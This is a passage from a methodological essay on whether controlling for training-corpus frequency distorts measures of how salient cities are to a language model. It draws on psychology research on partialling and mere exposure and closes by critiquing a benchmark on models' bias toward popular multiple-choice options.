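A defender of the over-control argument can add that a pretrained model, which has had only its initial training on text, has no contact with Paris except through that text. Any effect of the city's prominence on the model's lists must therefore come through the text, and removing the text's contribution would leave no prominence behind. On this view, residual salience is noise, or at best a record of the model's quirks.

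For a model trained only on text, the first part of this is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a frequency control removes only the count of mentions and the text contains much else. Imagine two cities with a million mentions each. Novelists, reporters and travel writers mention one of them, often as a standard for judging other cities, while most mentions of the other come from the address of a large mail-order company. A model could learn from the surrounding sentences that people treat the two very differently. In Zeldes and Lin's work on single documents, the spread and position of mentions similarly helped predict an entity's importance, alongside their number. These studies haven't shown that such differences change which cities a model lists, but the differences are a possible way for prominence to affect the list other than through the count. In the diagram, this effect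 is direct even though it passes through text, because "direct" means only that it does not pass through the count.

Most models that people use have also had later training on example answers and human ratings. This can change a model's answers a great deal, as Vo and colleagues' results for an OLMo model showed. If raters prefer answers with familiar cities, this training gives prominence another way to affect the model's answers that the corpus count doesn't capture. But later training may also push a model towards one standard answer for reasons unrelated to prominence, so the residual may reflect both prominence and these other effects.

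If prominence worked only through the count, the adjusted slope should be zero, but in the invented example it is 0.17. Measurement error could explain the difference. Kahneman (1965) pointed out that adjusting for an unreliable variable usually leaves partial correlations too high, because it removes only part of that variable's influence. A corpus count is an imperfect measure of exposure, as the problems with names like Nice and Reading show.

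A moderately noisy count is enough to make a purely indirect effect look partly direct. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects true differences. Dividing the product 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 by the count's reliability corrects for random error in the count. At a reliability of 0.875, the corrected product is 0.60, the same as the correlation between prominence and recall, so no direct effect remains. At 0.80, the product is 0.66, and the adjusted slope becomes −0.19 if prominence was measured without error. Counts of cities may be more reliable than this, since they differ by factors of thousands and a few missed mentions matter little on a logarithmic scale. Without an estimate of reliability, however, a small positive slope is weak evidence against the claim that prominence affects recall only through the count.

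### Comparing cities of equal frequency

Even a researcher who wants only the direct effect may not get it from the adjusted slope. Prominence raises a city's count, but so does repetition on menus and address pages. If two cities have the same count, less of the more prominent city's count must come from such repetition.

Suppose two cities have a million mentions each. Writers' interest accounts for 800,000 mentions of the first city and 400,000 of the second, and repeated drop-down menus account for the rest. If every mention affects recall equally, this difference doesn't bias a comparison of the two cities. But a menu of cities resembles an answer to "name ten cities", so a mention there may help recall more than a mention in a novel. If it does, the second city has an advantage that its total doesn't show, and a researcher who compares the two will underestimate the effect of prominence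 on recall.

This is the bias from adjusting for a common effect, and it can be large. Suppose that repetition is unrelated to prominence, and that increasing repetition by one standard deviation raises frequency by 0.5 standard deviations and recall by 0.2, not counting its effect on recall through frequency. The three correlations from the earlier example are compatible with these assumptions. Together they imply that prominence has a direct effect on recall of 0.34, twice the adjusted slope, and another effect of 0.26 through frequency.

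The bias can also run the other way. Perhaps the developer deleted many duplicate pages before training, while the researcher counted them all. At equal counts, the model would then have had less real exposure to the city with more menu mentions. If repetition lowers recall by 0.2 at a given count, the same correlations imply a direct effect of zero. The adjusted slope is 0.17 in either case.

Burks (1928) described a deliberately extreme example of the same mistake. A researcher studies 12-year-olds to see whether children who start school young progress faster, and holds their present grade constant. But present grade depends on both starting age and rate of progress. Among 12-year-olds in the sixth grade, a child who started at five has taken seven years to get there, and one who started at seven has taken five. Early starters will therefore always look slow within a grade, even though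 bright children may well start early and also skip grades.

Matching cities on an unreliable count causes a different error, which usually favours the more prominent city. Miller and Chapman explain the mechanism with Frederic Lord's 1967 example, in which boys weigh more than girls on average and neither average changes over a school year. A statistician matches boys and girls who weigh the same at the start. The matched boys are light for boys and the matched girls are heavy for girls, so over the year the boys tend to gain weight and the girls tend to lose it, each moving back towards the average for their sex. The statistician wrongly concludes that the school's diet affects the sexes differently.

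Suppose a researcher matches national capitals with industrial towns that have the same count. Capitals usually have high counts, so a capital with a low one is more likely than its partner to have been undercounted, for instance because the search missed one of its names. Its true exposure is probably higher than the town's, and it may come up earlier in the lists for that reason alone. Thorndike (1942) noted that this effect should be equal across matched groups drawn from equivalent populations. Capitals and industrial towns come from populations that differ, as will nearly all groups that a researcher compares to study prominence.

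### Meehl on social class

Psychologists had a version of this dispute long before language models, about controlling for social class rather than frequency. Meehl (1970), in *Nuisance variables and the ex post facto design*, warned against automatically assuming that the other variables cannot affect a control variable. Researchers who compared groups of people commonly partialled out social class because they assumed it was a cause of whatever they were studying. But a person's abilities and temperament can affect the class they end up in. If they do, removing class also removes part of the influence of those traits.

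City counts closely parallel the social class case. A researcher who subtracts frequency treats it as an outside influence on salience, although attention to a city is one of the things that made its name frequent in the corpus. The city case is easier to test, because researchers cannot replay someone's life with a different social class, but the owner of a corpus can change how often a name occurs and retrain a model, at least a small one.

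Meehl also pointed out that matching groups on one variable can make them differ more on others. Suppose a researcher compares people who left school early with people who finished, and matches them on their parents' income. Many of the early leavers in the matched sample will come from fairly rich families. Since most children from such families finish school, those who didn't may have had an unusual reason, such as a serious illness. The matched groups may therefore differ more in health than the unmatched groups did.

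Matching cities on counts can do the same. A famous city with as few mentions as an obscure one is unusual, and whatever makes it unusual may also affect recall. For example, Ho Chi Minh City is also called Saigon. A researcher who counts only the official name might pair it with a much less prominent city that has a single name. Ho Chi Minh City would then have appeared far more often in the model's training data than its partner, and the model's answers might be split between the two names. Adding up the names would fix this pair, but it wouldn't help with a city whose count is low because most people who write about it use a language that the corpus leaves out.

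## What remains after frequency is subtracted

Whichever causal diagram is right, fitting the line gives a researcher one residual for each city. The residual of 0.05 for Paris means only that the model names Paris more often than the city's count predicts. A city can be above the line for reasons that have little to do with priority, so a ranking of residuals is not necessarily a list of the model's priorities with the effect of repetition removed.

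One reason for a high residual is luck. By Sutrop's index, a small town that comes first in one of the 20 lists and appears in no other scores 1 / (20 × 1), or 0.05. If the regression line predicts roughly zero for the town, a single odd run gives it a residual as high as that of Paris.

Fitting a straight line can also distort the ranking, because the line can predict negative salience scores when the lowest possible score is zero. Suppose the line predicts 0.20 at 10 million mentions and drops by 0.08 with each tenfold decrease. At 10,000 mentions it predicts −0.04, so a town with that many mentions that the model never names in any list gets a residual of +0.04. That ranks the town above London, which has a score of 0.25 and 30 million mentions but a residual of only 0.01. A curve that levels off at zero avoids this problem.

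Errors in the count also end up in the residual. The residual for the city of Nice is too low if the count includes the adjective, and the residual for a city with several names is too high if the search covers only one of them. Some high residuals would reflect something real about the model and still not be priorities. For example, English speakers use Timbuktu as a byword for a remote place, so a model might name it more often than expected from its count.

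### How partialling changes a measure

Psychologists have studied what happens to a measure when they partial out what it shares with another. In *The Perils of Partialling*, Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) used data from 696 men in a minimum-security prison and three pairs of related scales for aggression and psychopathy. One pair, which 332 of the men completed, measures proactive aggression (unprovoked, to get something) and reactive aggression (a response to threat or frustration). The two scales correlated at 0.80.

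The study estimated how strongly each scale predicted 14 other measures, such as neuroticism and fearlessness, once with the scale alone and once with the other scale of the pair held constant. It then compared the sets of 14 coefficients using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 only if two sets are identical. The similarity between the two kinds of aggression was 0.98 before partialling and 0.02 afterwards. Raw proactive aggression had a similarity of only 0.41 to its own residual, so it was much closer to raw reactive aggression than to the adjusted version of itself.

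The correlation between two scales does not determine how much partialling will change them. In the interviewer-rated Psychopathy Checklist, the callous personality and antisocial lifestyle scales correlated at 0.50. Partialling hardly changed the lifestyle scale (0.98) but changed the personality scale almost completely (0.20). The personality scale's raw scores were associated with slightly more reactive aggression, though not significantly, while its residual scores were associated with significantly less.

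Lynam and colleagues chose cases where they expected trouble, and some of their scales were not very reliable. They also compared unstandardised coefficients, so long questionnaires with a wide range of scores, such as the one for egocentricity, strongly affect the similarity figures. The results show that a residual can behave like a different measure, but they do not show that it usually does.

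A researcher could run a similar check on cities by correlating both raw and residual salience with tourist numbers, news coverage, population and recognition in surveys, to see whether the pattern remains after frequency is subtracted. With the invented correlations from the previous section, raw salience correlates with prominence at 0.60 and residual salience at 0.11. Under either causal diagram, a city's rank on the residual is then a very weak indicator of its prominence.

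Lynam and colleagues also warn against combining findings from raw and residual scores as if both measured the same quantity. For example, a researcher might report that a model treats Paris as important, based on the raw scores, and that it favours small capitals over large industrial cities, based on the residuals. Like Wysocki and colleagues, they recommend publishing both sets of results. They add that researchers should decide which score a conclusion is about, and word any conclusion from an adjusted analysis in terms of the residual.

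Researchers easily forget that a residualized variable is different from the original. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, quote a study of word recognition that reports an effect of "residual meaningfulness" and then, within the same sentence, calls it "meaningfulness". They insist that a residual is the error left over from predicting the original variable, not a purified version of it. Researchers could make the same mistake with "residual salience" by treating it as salience.

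Experience with the original measures doesn't help much in predicting how their residuals will behave. *Perils of Partialing* (2026), which has nearly the same title as Lynam and colleagues' paper, tested whether clinical, social and personality psychologists could estimate how residual versions of anxiety and depression, and of antisocial and borderline personality disorder, would correlate with basic personality traits. They did poorly overall, and their accuracy depended partly on how strongly the original variables correlated and how much partialling changed the pattern of correlations.

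These experts were working with concepts that their fields have studied for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with the residual salience of cities in a language model, so a researcher's sense that a list of high residuals "looks right" is weak evidence. Still, the study doesn't show that residuals are meaningless. A partial correlation is hard to guess, but anyone who knows the three correlations among the variables can calculate it exactly.

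Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023), in *The Questionable Practice of Partialing to Refine Scores*, used two simulations to show how partialling can distort variables and their relations with other variables. They concluded that researchers should avoid it, with rare exceptions. Simulations can show that such distortion is possible, but how often it matters depends on the correlations in real data. Hoyle and colleagues prefer to define and measure a construct so that it needs no partialling. For cities, that would mean designing a task in which repetition has less influence on the answers, instead of correcting the answers afterwards.

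### The case for holding frequency constant

Other psychologists think these worries come from misleading wording. *The Advantages of Partialling Perfectionistic Strivings and Perfectionistic Concerns* (Stoeber and Gaudreau, 2016) defends partialling in perfectionism research, which distinguishes strivings (very high standards for oneself) from concerns (fear of mistakes and of other people's judgment). Andrew Hill had argued in 2014 that strivings with the concerns partialled out are no longer perfectionism. Stoeber and Gaudreau reply that partialling is better described as holding concerns constant than as removing something from strivings.

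In their example, strivings and concerns correlate at 0.50, strivings and anxiety at 0.10, and concerns and anxiety at 0.50. The partial correlation between strivings and anxiety, controlling for concerns, is −0.20. The change of sign is not a statistical artifact. Of two people picked at random, the one with higher strivings will on average be slightly more anxious, but if the two have equal concerns, the one with higher strivings will on average be less anxious.

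The same applies to cities. If two cities are picked at random, the more prominent one will usually have the higher salience. Prominence makes much less difference between two cities with equal counts, and the partial correlation of 0.16 in the earlier example shows only this.

The defence is less convincing for the residual of a single famous city. Holding frequency constant for Paris requires other cities with about as many mentions, and there are very few. The residual of Paris therefore depends heavily on how the researcher extends the fitted line or curve to the highest frequencies.

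Stoeber and Gaudreau also rely on the overlap between strivings and concerns being moderate. The two usually correlate at no more than 0.60, so they share at most 36% of their variance, and many people are high in only one of them. In two studies they cite, 37 to 46% of participants described themselves as high in strivings and low in concerns. In the invented example, prominence and frequency share 56% of their variance. Very prominent cities may rarely have few mentions in a large corpus, unless the corpus leaves out their language.

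They concede that the two partialled effects leave out whatever strivings and concerns share, and that this shared part may be what makes both perfectionistic. The equivalent for cities would be that prominence and frequency share fame itself. Holding frequency constant would then still answer a valid question, but the answer would leave out most of what people mean by a famous city.

### Noise in the residual

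A residual with a clear meaning can still be too noisy to use. If a salience score has a reliability of 0.85, a second set of lists would give scores that correlate with the first at about 0.85. Lynam and colleagues give a formula for what happens to reliability after partialling:

reliability of the residual = (reliability − r²) / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the salience score and the logarithm of the count, and the formula holds only if the count has no measurement error. Frequency cannot predict the noise in the lists, so the regression removes only variance that reflects true differences, which lowers reliability. At r = 0.75, the regression removes 56% of the variance and leaves 44%. Noise still makes up 15 of those 44 percentage points, so reliability drops to 0.66.

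| Correlation of salience with the count | Variance removed | Correlation of the residual with the original score | Reliability of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.44 | 0.21 |

For the last row, Lynam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.316 between residual and original, but their own formula, √(1 − r²), gives 0.44. At r = 0.90, about four fifths of the differences between residuals are noise, and a new set of lists would produce a very different ranking of cities. The better frequency explains salience, the less we can learn from the residuals. *Important considerations in using statistical procedures to control for nuisance variables* recommends reporting how much variance the residual shares with the original variable, so that readers can judge whether both still reflect the same construct. The shared variance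 in the middle row is 44%.

Stoeber and Gaudreau think reliability is rarely a problem in their field, because perfectionism scales usually have reliabilities above 0.80. But with a reliability of 0.80 and an overlap of 0.60, the formula gives 0.69. That may be high enough for a correlation across hundreds of people or cities, but it is low for a statement about a single person or city.

Researchers who study language models can at least collect more lists easily. With four times as many lists, and independent noise in each, the residual's reliability would rise from 0.66 to 0.88 in the middle row and from 0.21 to 0.52 in the last. The extra lists should vary the wording of the request, because repeating one prompt also repeats any quirk of its phrasing. More lists would not correct errors in the count. Nice would get the same wrong residual every time, so a perfectly repeatable residual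 can still result from a counting mistake.

### When the control removes too little

A poor frequency count can also cause under-control, in which some of the influence of exposure stays in the result and is mistaken for another effect. Kahneman's *Control of Spurious Association and the Reliability of the Controlled Variable* (1965) showed that this bias affects matched groups and analysis of covariance as well as partial correlation. Even Meehl, who warned of the opposite error, called this an important contribution.

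Suppose that exposure explains everything. A city's true exposure correlates at 0.75 with its prominence and at 0.70 with recall, and prominence makes no difference to recall once exposure is held constant. Prominence and recall then correlate at 0.75 × 0.70, or 0.525, and adjusting for true exposure would bring this to zero. But the researcher has only a count with a reliability of 0.80. Kahneman's equation, as Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, restate it, gives the partial correlation that remains:

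(0.525 − 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80 × 0.75²) × (1 − 0.80 × 0.70²)) = 0.105 / 0.578 = 0.18

The true value is zero, but the result is slightly larger than the 0.16 in the earlier example, which could have been mistaken for a direct effect of prominence. The false correlation would be 0.05 with a reliability of 0.95 and 0.36 with a reliability of 0.50.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature brought the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, adjusting for the ratings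 left a spurious correlation in 92% of cases.

Larger samples make this worse because they make any correlation easier to detect, including a false one. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find an independent effect at the usual 5% threshold. With 3,000 observations, correlations of 0.3 and measures with a reliability of 0.80, the rate was 16%. With 30,000 observations and weaker correlations of 0.2, it was 25%, and at a reliability of 0.40 it reached 76%. Adding thousands of small towns to the sample therefore doesn't prevent the error. In the example above, the false correlation of 0.18 becomes statistically significant once the sample exceeds about 120 cities.

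Sorjonen and colleagues give a formula for how reliable the control variable must be before an adjusted effect is convincing. If the confidence interval for the previous section's adjusted slope of 0.17 went down to 0.10, the corpus count would need a reliability of at least 0.92. The formula covers only one predictor and one control, and it accounts for random error but not systematic error, such as a corpus that undercounts cities in one part of the world.

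One analysis can over-control and under-control at once, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel. If attention to a city raises its count and the count is also noisy, the adjusted slope can underestimate the total effect of prominence and overestimate the direct effect.

### Estimating exposure for closed models

The reliability of a count is hardest to judge when the developer has not published the training text and the count has to come from a substitute corpus. The developer may have filtered its text differently, removed more duplicates, repeated favoured sources or bought material that no public collection contains. Each difference adds error to the count, and nobody outside the company can tell how much.

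*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith, Wiegreffe and Elazar, describes a way to estimate exposure from the model itself. The method starts from simple facts, such as the capital of each country. When asked for the capital of France, a model transforms an internal representation of France, a long list of numbers, into another representation, from which it produces the answer "Paris". The full computation is complicated, but for some kinds of fact a single linear transformation approximates it well in nearly every case.

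Merullo and colleagues fitted such transformations for 24 kinds of fact, using eight examples for each. They tested how often the transformation gave the same answer as the model, and how often they could use it to edit the representation of one country so that the model named the capital of another. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, editing success correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms of a fact, such as France and Paris, occurred together in training.

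They then used this relation in reverse, training a statistical model to predict counts from the quality of the transformations, the language model's accuracy and its confidence in the right answer. For kinds of fact the statistical model had not seen, about 70% of its estimates for the answer term were within a factor of ten of the true count. Using only accuracy and confidence was barely better than guessing the average. The method also transferred to some extent between language models with different training text. When fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, it came within a factor of ten for 65% of terms, compared with 31% for guessing the average. When fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

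Some estimates were far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The estimate was 5,826 when the researchers started from her son Prince William and 131 when they started from Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was too high by a factor of 346.

The typical error on held-out facts was about a factor of eight, which would leave a lot of exposure uncontrolled. As a rough guide, if the errors are random and the true counts of cities have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the reliability of the estimates would be about 0.43. In the example where exposure explains everything, the false partial correlation would then be 0.39 instead of 0.18.

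The method may also remove too much. It depends partly on how confidently the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, which is close to recall itself. If writers' interest in Paris makes the model represent the city better than its count alone would, the frequency estimate may already include some of that interest, and subtracting the estimate would remove that interest too. Because the method needs a model's internals, it could help with models whose developers publish the trained parameters but not the training text. Outside researchers cannot use it on models they can reach only through a chat window or programming interface.

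### Which cities survive matching

Frequency matching also changes which cities the result is about. Suppose a researcher splits cities into a more prominent half and a less prominent half, then pairs each city with one from the other half that has the same corpus count. If prominence and the logarithm of the count are normally distributed and correlate at 0.75, matching keeps at most 46% of the cities. Among cities whose log count is two standard deviations above average, only about 1% belong to the less prominent half, so almost all of the others have no match.

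The partners that do exist are often as unusual as Ho Chi Minh City was in the earlier example. A little-known city with millions of mentions probably has that many because of something like a shared name or a company's address. A comparison of such pairs may be accurate for those cities but generalize poorly to Paris and Dhaka.

Researchers on spoken words often use this design. They divide words into "low" and "high" on some property, such as the number of similar-sounding words, and select a subset from each group so that the two subsets are balanced on other variables. Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues used word-recognition data to show that this can lead to wrong conclusions in *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom* (2018), and developed the argument in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (2019). Part of the difficulty is that a researcher can usually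 find many balanced subsets, which may give different answers. With cities, one could draw a few hundred matched sets by a fixed rule and report how much the result varies among them.

Matching on variables besides frequency, such as population and language, shrinks the sample further. Wurm and Fisicaro mention studies of word processing with 18 and 19 predictors, and consider it virtually inconceivable to match words on all but one or two of them.

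Kahneman recommends matching on true scores to avoid pairing capitals with industrial towns that only look equal in exposure. A researcher can estimate a true score by moving the observed count part of the way towards its group's average. Suppose that capitals average 1 million mentions and industrial towns about 32,000, or 6 and 4.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A capital and a town each have 100,000 mentions, or 5 on that scale. With a reliability of 0.80, the best estimate is 6 − 0.80 × 1 = 5.2 for the capital and 4.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 4.9 for the town. A difference of 0.3 on this scale is a factor of two, so the model has probably had about twice as much exposure to the capital as to the town.

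## When exposure is mistaken for preference

A researcher who doesn't control for frequency can make the opposite mistake of treating mere repetition as a sign of what a model favours. Two imagined cases illustrate this.

Suppose that a scraper, the program that collects web pages for a training corpus, mistakenly saves one page about a small town a thousand times. The page names the town five times, so the corpus gains about 5,000 mentions. If nobody deletes the copies, the model will probably name the town more readily when it lists cities. The over-control argument doesn't apply to these mentions, because a software fault produced them rather than people's attention to the town. Subtracting frequency is the right correction, as long as the researcher counts the copies. If the researcher instead counted mentions in a cleaned version of the corpus, the town would have a low count and a high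 residual, which would look like a preference.

Suppose a model lists twentieth-century rulers and names a notorious tyrant near the top. Historians, survivors and journalists have written about him constantly, nearly always to condemn him. His early place is a fair sign of his prominence, so subtracting his mentions would remove some of that prominence from the measure. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model approves of him, and a frequency control doesn't prevent that mistake. If the model names him even more often than his mention count predicts, the resulting high residual isn't a sign of approval either.

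A frequency control can test whether repetition explains an item's high place in a list, but it can't turn a salience score into a measure of liking. Salience and liking are easy to confuse because, among people, frequency and liking often go together.

### Word counts and liking

The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1965 report *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, which became a journal article in 1968. Zajonc collected 154 pairs of opposites, keeping a pair only if all ten judges shown one word and all ten shown the other named its partner as the opposite. He then asked 100 students which word in each pair had the more favourable meaning, and compared their answers with how often each word appeared in 4.5 million words of print.

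The preferred word was rarer in only 28 pairs, including six of the 77 on which the students agreed most. "Happiness" occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times, and "love" was almost seven times as common as "hate". Since the world is not nearly that happy, Zajonc concluded that word counts represent reality badly but are "extraordinarily accurate in representing real values".

If that is right, subtracting a word's count also subtracts some of what people value. But grammar explains part of the pattern. Many of the pairs contain a word and its negation, and a prefixed word is usually rarer than its root, whatever it means. When the students preferred the negated form, as with "unselfish", "unlimited" and "informal", that form was usually still the rarer one, although "independent" and "infinite" are exceptions.

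Zajonc also recognized that the frequency of individual words doesn't show how often people say good or bad things overall. His colleague Warren Norman had students sort adjectives into good and bad, and the bad pile was about 2.3 times as large. The preferred words in the antonym pairs were on average 2.3 times as frequent as their opposites. People may therefore talk about good and bad things equally often, but use a wider range of words for the bad. This matters less for cities, since most have only one or two names.

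Zajonc also had students rank ten American cities by how much they would like to live there, and the ranking correlated at 0.85 with the word counts. Boston and Chicago, with 255 and 621 mentions, ranked highest, and El Paso and Saginaw, with one and two, ranked lowest. But San Diego, with nine mentions, came fourth, ahead of Baltimore with 68. The correlation is probably higher than it would be for cities picked at random, because Zajonc chose names whose counts were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 621.

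For ten countries, the correlation between how often a country was mentioned and how much students liked it was 0.89, but Germany did not fit well. It had 224 mentions, more than any other country except England, yet students liked Canada, Holland and Greece better. The count used text from the late 1920s and early 1930s, so it could not reflect what the students knew about the Second World War.

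None of these correlations shows whether people like things because they meet them often, or meet them often because they like them. Zajonc gave the example of roses, which growers may plant because people like them, but which people may also like because they see so many. He thought both explanations applied to corn. American farmers grow a lot of it because Americans like it, but many Europeans, who rarely see corn, are repelled by the idea of eating it, so the American taste for it is probably learned. Across seven vegetables, the tonnage grown on American farms correlated at 0.96 with how much high-school students liked them.

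Letters of the alphabet are a clearer case. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.84 between how often a letter occurs in English and how much people like the look of it. People's liking for a letter's shape cannot be what makes it common in English.

In 1969 the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood emphasised the other direction, in which liking comes first and frequency follows. Their "Pollyanna hypothesis" holds that people everywhere tend to talk about the bright side of life. *A Positivity Bias in Written and Spoken English* adds that this tendency is stronger in the everyday speech of women and of people high in extraversion and agreeableness. Exposure can't easily explain these differences, because these speakers hear much the same language as everyone else. A later study with more ratings, *Affective biases in English are bi-dimensional* (2014), argues that pleasantness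 alone is too simple a description because emotional intensity also matters.

A city's corpus count is a poor measure of how much people like it, even if people do write more about the places they like, because the count also includes duplicated pages and condemnations.

### Repeated exposure in the laboratory

To test whether exposure alone can cause liking, an experimenter has to control what each person sees and how often. In a 1960 study, Johnson, Thomson and Frincke had people pronounce nonsense words up to ten times, and the repeated words came to seem better. But everyone saw "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once, so the sound of the words could have caused the difference.

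Zajonc solved this by rotating twelve words through six frequencies: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 showings, so a word that some students saw 25 times was new to others. He then told the students that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess on a seven-point scale whether each meant something good or bad. All twelve words got better ratings from students who had seen them at least five times than from those who had seen them twice or less. The same was true of eleven of twelve Chinese characters, which students only looked at for about two seconds each time. The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so each further showing added less.

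The students may have guessed that a word meant something good without liking it, reasoning that common words tend to be pleasant, as the antonym pairs suggest. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with yearbook photographs of men and asked students how much they might like each man. The effect was less clear, appearing for nine of the twelve faces, but it was still statistically significant. Psychologists now call it the mere-exposure effect.

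Later research found the exposure effect to be real but modest. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments put the average correlation at 0.26, and the effect typically peaks after 10 to 20 showings. It also depends on what people are asked to rate. Kail and Freeman (1973), in *Sequence redundancy, rating dimensions, and the exposure effect*, showed 20 students five Chinese characters between 0 and 243 times. The more often students saw a character, the more stable but less interesting they guessed its meaning to be. Their ratings of how beneficial or attractive the meaning was showed no clear trend.

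Liking can even fall with enough exposure. In *Liking words as a function of the experienced frequency of their occurrence*, Sluckin, Colman and Hargreaves tested words ranging from very unfamiliar to very familiar and found that liking rose with familiarity and then declined. If the same is true of city names, further mentions of Paris should add little to people's liking for it and might reduce it. Repetition probably wouldn't help the tyrant either, since in a 1977 experiment people came to dislike others more if they had disliked them from the start.

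We also can't assume that language models share this effect. According to *Word of mouth*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, people who read a word repeatedly get better at pronouncing it, even silently, and enjoy the greater ease. Topolinski and Strack tested this in 2009 by repeating Zajonc's nonsense-word experiment while keeping participants' mouths busy with other movements. Pronunciation can't be the whole explanation, since Zajonc's students could not pronounce the Chinese characters. But a language model has no mouth to train, and Zajonc's own suggestion, that animals gradually lose their fear of a new object that does them no harm, doesn't fit a model either.

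In pretraining, a model learns which words are likely to follow which. Training on thousands of condemnations of a tyrant makes the model more likely to produce his name, but also more likely to follow it with a condemnation. This doesn't require the model to favour him when it has to choose. Researchers have to test whether exposure affects a model's choices.

### Popular wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions come closer to such a test than free recall, because the model sees every option and doesn't have to produce one itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PopMCQ, a benchmark built from 12,210 factual questions in four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Page views only approximate exposure, though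 Mozafari and colleagues found that they separate well-known from obscure entities much as corpus counts do.

Each question then appeared in six versions with different wrong options. Abdallah and colleagues gave all of them to 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi. These are the average scores over all models and datasets, before and after a correction called PopDebias:

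| Wrong options | Accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Three in descending popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| One very popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| One very popular and two obscure, with "none of the above" as the right answer | 14.5% | 25.9% |

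The paper's most striking numbers come from the version with the three most popular wrong options, and most of them result from the design. In a check on five models, 99.8% of the errors favoured an option more popular than the right answer. But every wrong option in this version is more popular than the right answer, so about 100% of the errors from random guessing would do the same.

The same problem affects the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option, which averaged −0.86 over the 22 models on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several steps of reasoning. If every right answer were less popular than every wrong answer in the dataset, a random guesser, who is right a quarter of the time, would have a correlation of −√(3 × 0.25 × 0.75), or −0.75. The abstract also reports that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, but that figure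 comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It got about 69% of the MuSiQue questions wrong in this version and just as many wrong with random options.

Accuracy is more informative, because the design doesn't determine it. If popular wrong answers attract models, accuracy on the same questions should rise when less popular ones replace them. On average it fell slightly, from 43.8% to 43.3%. On EntityQuestions, which supplies more than three quarters of the questions, average accuracy was 51.0% with the most popular wrong options and 44.6% with the less popular ones.

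Abdallah and colleagues point out that about 29% of the errors with popular options turn into right answers when the options are less popular. They take this as evidence that popularity, rather than ignorance, caused those errors. But on EntityQuestions, 14% of all answers went from wrong to right, while the accuracy figures imply that about 21% went from right to wrong.

This comparison deserves limited weight because the researchers used the random options whenever GPT-4o's list contained too few obscure candidates, and this must have happened often. On MuSiQue, the models' choices in the "less popular" version were on average slightly more popular than the right answer, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. The comparison with explicitly random options avoids this problem, and it doesn't show a loss either.

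The paper suggests that very famous wrong answers may be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide their attraction. This is possible, but the ratings give it little support, since GPT-4o rated more popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible overall, with rank correlations of about 0.2.

Other results do suggest a real pull toward popular options. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with one very popular option and two of medium popularity than with random options. When the right answer was "none of the above", models chose the very popular option 34% of the time and the right answer 11%. The two obscure options made up the other 55%, or about 27% each, so the very popular option had a moderate advantage over each.

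The clearest evidence comes from larger commercial models, which Abdallah and colleagues tested on the 874 MuSiQue questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% with the less popular options and 58.7% with the most popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, and the random options mixed into the "less popular" version would tend to make them smaller. When popular options replaced random ones, the reasoning model o1-mini lost less accuracy than the other commercial models, falling from 70.1% to 64.5%. Developers have since released newer models, and these results don't show whether popular options still lower accuracy in them.

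Even a strong pull toward the more famous name in this task would not be a preference. In one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. This was a factual error, and it doesn't show which queen the model would favour if the question were about value.

### Dividing out popularity

PopDebias applies the method of dividing out a prior to these questions. Abdallah and colleagues assume that a model's probability for each option is the product of two parts:

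observed probability ∝ popularity prior × popularity-free belief

Dividing by the prior should then leave the belief. To estimate how strong the prior is, they fit a small regression on about 10% of the questions, using the right answers. It predicts how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer, from features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its choice. This prediction becomes the bias strength, b. The method then multiplies each option's probability by

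1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the paper's worked example, b is 0.732:

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| C (right answer) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

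The model's choice changes from A to C. A final step moves all the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change their order.

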